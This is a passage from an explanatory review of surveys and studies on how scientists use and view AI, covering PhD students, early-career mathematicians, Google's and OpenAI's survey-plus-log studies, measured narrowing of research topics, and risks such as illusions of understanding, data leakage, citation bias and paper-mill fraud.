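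Many students in the largest group seem to have had mild preferences about AI and no firm rule. The paper describes this group as accepting AI for literature and resisting it elsewhere, which makes the boundary sound sharper than it is. An estimated 60% of the group were comfortable with AI summaries, but 33% were also comfortable with AI writing, while 42% were uncomfortable with it. Slightly more were comfortable with AI for experiments (36%) than uncomfortable (33%).

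Some students used AI despite being uncomfortable with it. Only 16% never used it in their PhD research, while 34% were uncomfortable throughout, so at least half of the uncomfortable group must have used it at least occasionally. The survey did not ask why students were uncomfortable. They may have been uneasy because AI makes mistakes, because using it felt like cheating, or because they were using it for skills that a PhD is supposed to teach.

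Students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely than those in medicine and health to be uncomfortable throughout rather than belong to the largest group. Students in the first two years of a PhD did not differ detectably from those further along. The career-stage differences in other surveys may therefore appear only over longer spans of a career, such as from doctoral student to professor. Angelini and Lyrvall point out that the sample is self-selected, so it cannot be used to estimate how common each group is among PhD students in general.

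### Early-career mathematicians

Concern about careers was much stronger in a 2026 survey of young mathematicians, whose field AI had begun to change more abruptly. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers between 17 September and 8 October. In the preceding months AI had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and in September it generated a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

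The organisers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked colleagues elsewhere to forward the questionnaire to their departments. It also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. Answers came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly American, but nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. This sample was recruited more loosely than any other here, and people upset about AI had an obvious reason to respond. The organisers call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn against blanket statements about what mathematicians believe.

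Of the respondents, 69.9% said the probability that they would continue in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) both presented this in their headlines as people reconsidering their careers or thinking of leaving. The result shows less than that, because someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% would also have answered that it had decreased.

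The mathematicians' other answers were also pessimistic. Radar Digital reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty in securing an academic post, and DeepTech reports that more than three quarters felt less motivated to do research. The European grant holders surveyed in 2023 had mostly dismissed the threat to scientific careers. The two groups differed in field and seniority as well as survey year, so comparing them cannot show how much opinion has changed. Researchers who already have large grants also have less to fear from the job market.

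Career fears help explain why young researchers can use AI heavily and still dislike its effect on their profession. DeepTech reported that more than half of the mathematicians who used AI for research did not enjoy it. Of the 181 who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% covered at least part of the cost themselves. In written comments, several described pressure to keep up with colleagues who publish faster with AI. One student avoided AI in order to learn to solve problems, but saw that students who used it had more publications.

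Brandenberger and colleagues also asked which issues worried respondents significantly. Optimists and pessimists agreed most in their worries about AI's implications beyond mathematics, the strain on peer reviewers, and unequal access to computing power. In the comments, respondents also expressed a fear that mathematicians will stop sharing ideas. Some had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work or publish partial results, because someone else could use a model to finish the work first. One lab showed its work in progress to a visiting student, who later sent back an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

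Some comments were positive or mixed. Some respondents said AI helped them understand papers faster or find a technical result in a textbook of thousands of pages. One hoped that AI would end the pressure to publish constantly, because new results would no longer count as much. Another said they got stuck less often but had missed obvious observations, because it is hard to look for a sixth idea after AI has supplied five.

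One of the four fears in Nature's survey was a loss of understanding. In mathematics, this can mean that a proof is correct but nobody has learned much from it. One respondent wrote of AI-generated proofs, "I know the proof is correct, but I don't know why it is correct." Another had lost several weeks on a project because an important paper was AI-generated and none of its human authors could explain it clearly.

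Almost everyone had answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released AI solutions to more than 700 open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude model completed a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which also settles the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. According to DeepTech, the proof had about 17 million lines of code, which a computer had checked but mathematicians had not yet had time to understand.

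## Surveys by AI companies, and views compared with measured effects

AI companies survey scientists too, and unlike publishers or employers, they also have logs of what people type into their products. In autumn 2026, Google and OpenAI each published a study that combined a survey with these logs. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) is a related study of 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. Scientists in the Google and OpenAI surveys reported large benefits for their own work. Other researchers have analysed published papers to try to find out whether science as a whole has also gained.

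### Google's survey

For Google's study, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, recruited through online panels of people who had signed up to answer questionnaires. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that frequent AI users may therefore be over-represented. Nearly half of the respondents (46.6%) used AI every day, and only 7.2% used it rarely or never. In the German survey of June 2024, about a quarter used AI daily. Use probably grew between the two surveys, but their recruitment methods differed too much to tell by how much.

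On average, respondents said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. This estimate is more specific than the 85% of Wiley's respondents who said AI had made them more efficient, but it still relies on respondents guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. Among those who saved time, nearly nine in ten spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for checking, someone who spends a quarter of that time checking saves just over five hours.

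Faster desk work also leaves scientists waiting for slower stages of research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A chemist can get 20 candidate compounds from a chatbot in a minute but may still need weeks to make one. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that the experiments machines can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Mathematicians and computer scientists can often check an AI's answer on a computer, but Gamble (2026) points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that checking a prediction in the physical sciences can mean running the experiment itself.

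A growing backlog is not necessarily a good sign. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. If he is right, laboratories need more capacity to test them, but AI may instead be producing mostly plausible but weak ideas that scientists must sort through. A backlog may also grow for reasons other than AI, such as a cut in a laboratory's budget.

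### OpenAI's ten-year question

OpenAI studied a narrower group, scientists enrolled in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. The programme gives researchers at selected academic institutions free access to the company's most advanced models (OpenAI, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). For *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed messages from 1,819 enrolled scientists and surveyed 251 participants. All three have ties to OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor.

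OpenAI's summary of its survey, *Science at the Frontier*, highlights that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the figure comes from a question that asked respondents to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and to estimate how long it would take with AI. Of the 250 who answered, 244 (97.6%) expected it sooner. Seventy-two percent expected to gain at least three years, including 21.6% who expected to gain seven to ten. The 98% therefore includes about a quarter of respondents who expected to gain less than three years.

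The question assumes that the discovery will happen and asks only when. A scientist who thinks AI will also produce more false results, or draw attention away from other discoveries, could still answer "sooner". Someone with all four of the fears in Nature's survey could therefore be among the 98%.

*科学家拿AI干什么？* (Zhidongxi, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's summary of the study, reports that 31% of respondents in mathematics and statistics expected the ten-year discovery within three years, compared with 10% in engineering. This fits the bottleneck Google's respondents described, because engineers have to build and test things. But the 250 respondents were spread over several fields, so the percentage for each field is based on few people and is rough.

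The respondents are not representative of scientists in general. They had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then chose to answer a survey about AI, and people who expect little from AI have little reason to do either. The 251 respondents are equivalent to about 14% of the scientists in the logs and about 1% of the 20,000 researchers who had joined the programme by November. Even if all 20,000 had answered, the survey would have left out everyone who never applied. The European Research Council's survey had a similar limit because it covered only grant holders who already worked with AI.

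### Expectations, estimates and measurements

The 97.6% is an expectation about the future, but OpenAI's respondents also estimated AI's effect on their current work. They thought that producing the same quantity and quality of work without AI would take 1.9 times as long, on average across eight kinds of research activity. The estimates ranged from 1.35 times for administration to 2.83 times for writing research software.

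The two surveys are compatible if AI helps with only part of the week. If the 1.9 figure applied to about eight hours of AI-assisted work, scientists would save roughly seven hours compared with doing the same work without AI, which is what Google's respondents reported. The saving would be 36 hours if the figure applied to a whole 40-hour week.

The same distinction matters for the ten-year discovery, which half of respondents expected to come three to six years sooner. If AI made every part of the work 1.9 times as fast, the discovery would take 5.3 years, or 4.7 years less. If half of the work were experiments that AI could not speed up, it would take 7.6 years, or 2.4 years less. Many respondents must therefore expect AI to help with most of the work, or to become much better within the ten years. The second expectation is reasonable given how fast AI has improved, but scientists' present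 experience cannot confirm it.

Their estimates of present savings may be wrong too. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville as saying that people are poor judges of their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. An experiment with programmers supports him. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer when they could use it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown probably no longer holds, but the size of the misjudgement is still a reason to time scientists' work before relying on their estimates.

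### What usage logs add

Logs avoid errors of memory and can reveal behaviour that people might not admit to. OpenAI's logs cover 580,186 scientific messages from 20 August to 22 September 2026. On average, 27.7% of a scientist's messages were for reading and learning, and 26.9% were for writing and communication. According to 许, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told Nature that authors use AI for writing far more often than they acknowledge. More than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or ban AI in peer review. In Nature's 2023 survey, only 16% of respondents thought AI was adequate for that task.

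These figures depend on software that sorted the messages. To protect privacy, the OpenAI team did not read the messages, so it could not check by hand whether the software had, for example, mislabeled reviewing someone else's manuscript as improving one's own. Google's team also used automatic classifiers. From about 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model, it removed those unrelated to work, kept those linked to occupations in which research is common, and picked out the scientific conversations. It found that people in scientific occupations use Gemini more than their share of employment would suggest.

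The number of messages is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. In OpenAI's study, only 0.4% of the average scientist's messages asked ChatGPT to carry out research from start to finish. One such request can take a model hours to complete, while a scientist polishing a paragraph may send ten messages in ten minutes.

Logs and surveys provide complementary evidence about how scientists check AI output. On average, scientists followed up 31.8% of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. This is not an error rate, because many people ask for a second draft of text that is already good. It also leaves out the checking that scientists do elsewhere, such as opening a cited paper or rerunning an analysis. In the survey, 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, making it the most common one. Google's respondents described a similar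 burden, so the finding does not depend on one company's users or one way of asking.

Logs do not record what happened to the output. In the OpenAI study, 68% of scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. They asked it to improve an idea they already had in about 36% of messages about ideas, and to propose research questions in about 23%. Liao told Nature that an important open question is how many AI-generated ideas reach the final papers and what wider effects they have.

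### More papers on fewer topics

Published papers offer some evidence about those wider effects. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier.

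To measure the range of topics, the team placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Papers that used AI covered a smaller area than other papers, and the team estimates that AI shrinks the range of topics by 4.6%. Papers that used AI also led to 22% less engagement among later researchers, measured by how often papers that cite the same work also cite one another. The team's explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws scientists towards established questions.

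These measurements do not prove that AI caused the differences. Scientists who adopt AI early may already have had more money, larger teams or more ambition, any of which would raise their output and citations. A threefold difference in papers therefore doesn't mean that an average scientist who adopts AI will publish three times as much. The analysis also covers decades of machine learning, much of it using specialised models, and titles and abstracts rarely show that an author used ChatGPT to edit the text. So it provides more evidence about AlphaFold and its predecessors than about the chatbots that most surveys cover.

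Most of Google's respondents said AI was broadening research agendas and raising ambition in their fields, but nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, warned in Nature's coverage of the OpenAI study that scientists who take their ideas from AI may crowd into the same popular topics.

Individual scientists can study more topics while science as a whole studies fewer. For example, 100 scientists might each study a different topic. If AI lets each of them take on three topics, but they all choose from the same 50 popular ones, each scientist studies three times as many topics while the group studies at most half as many. No scientist would notice this decline from their own work, and surveys are mainly about scientists' own work, so they are badly suited to detecting it.

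### Could scientists be mistaken about what they understand?

Messeri and Crockett's argument about illusions of understanding concerns this kind of blind spot. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI: an "oracle" that searches and summarises the literature, a "surrogate" that supplies data in place of human participants, a "quant" that analyses data too large or complex for people, and an "arbiter" that judges the merit of papers and proposals.

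Messeri and Crockett start from research in psychology, which finds that people constantly rely on knowledge that others hold and easily mistake it for their own. Most people feel they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who trust an AI system may make the same mistake with its knowledge, and so believe they can explain something they can only predict. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can help to test. And they may regard AI as free of any point of view, although its output reflects the choices of its developers and the people whose data trained it. As AI methods spread, fewer scientists would be left working in other ways who could notice these mistakes.

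This is an argument, not a measurement. The psychological findings behind it are well established, but they mostly concern ordinary people and everyday objects, and scientists have professional habits of doubt. Long before AI, scientists also worked productively with instruments they did not fully understand. A protein structure predicted by AlphaFold can help a biologist design the experiment that explains how the protein works.

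The narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured is consistent with the argument, but neither their study nor the Google and OpenAI surveys tested what scientists understood or believed they understood. The mathematician who knew that a proof was correct but not why is a case of lost understanding without illusion, because that person was aware of the gap. A direct test could ask scientists to rate their understanding of a result they had obtained with or without AI, and then explain it to an expert. If the AI users rated themselves as highly as the others but explained the result less well, that would be evidence of an illusion.

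### Irreproducible results, bias and fraud

The clearest count of irreproducible results comes from research on data leakage between training and test sets. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. It also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. Correcting the errors largely removed this advantage. The count shows that leakage is widespread, but it can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody had checked a random sample of papers from all 17 fields. It also predates the wide use of chatbots in research.

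In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) measured bias in how language models choose references. They removed the references from computer science papers and asked several models to suggest what belonged in the gaps. The models favoured highly cited papers more strongly than the human authors had. A scientist who accepts such suggestions would help famous papers become more famous. The experiment did not measure how often scientists accept them, and newer systems that search the literature may choose differently. It also covers only one kind of bias, which is a different problem from a medical model failing on patients missing from its training data.

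Scientific fraud has grown quickly, but AI's share in it is unknown. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake or worthless papers to researchers who need publications. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole takes about 15 years to double. Paper mills were thriving before ChatGPT, and the estimate does not separate fakes made with AI from other fakes. A good AI-generated fake is also harder to catch than a clumsy one, so detected fraud could stay level or fall while actual fraud rises.
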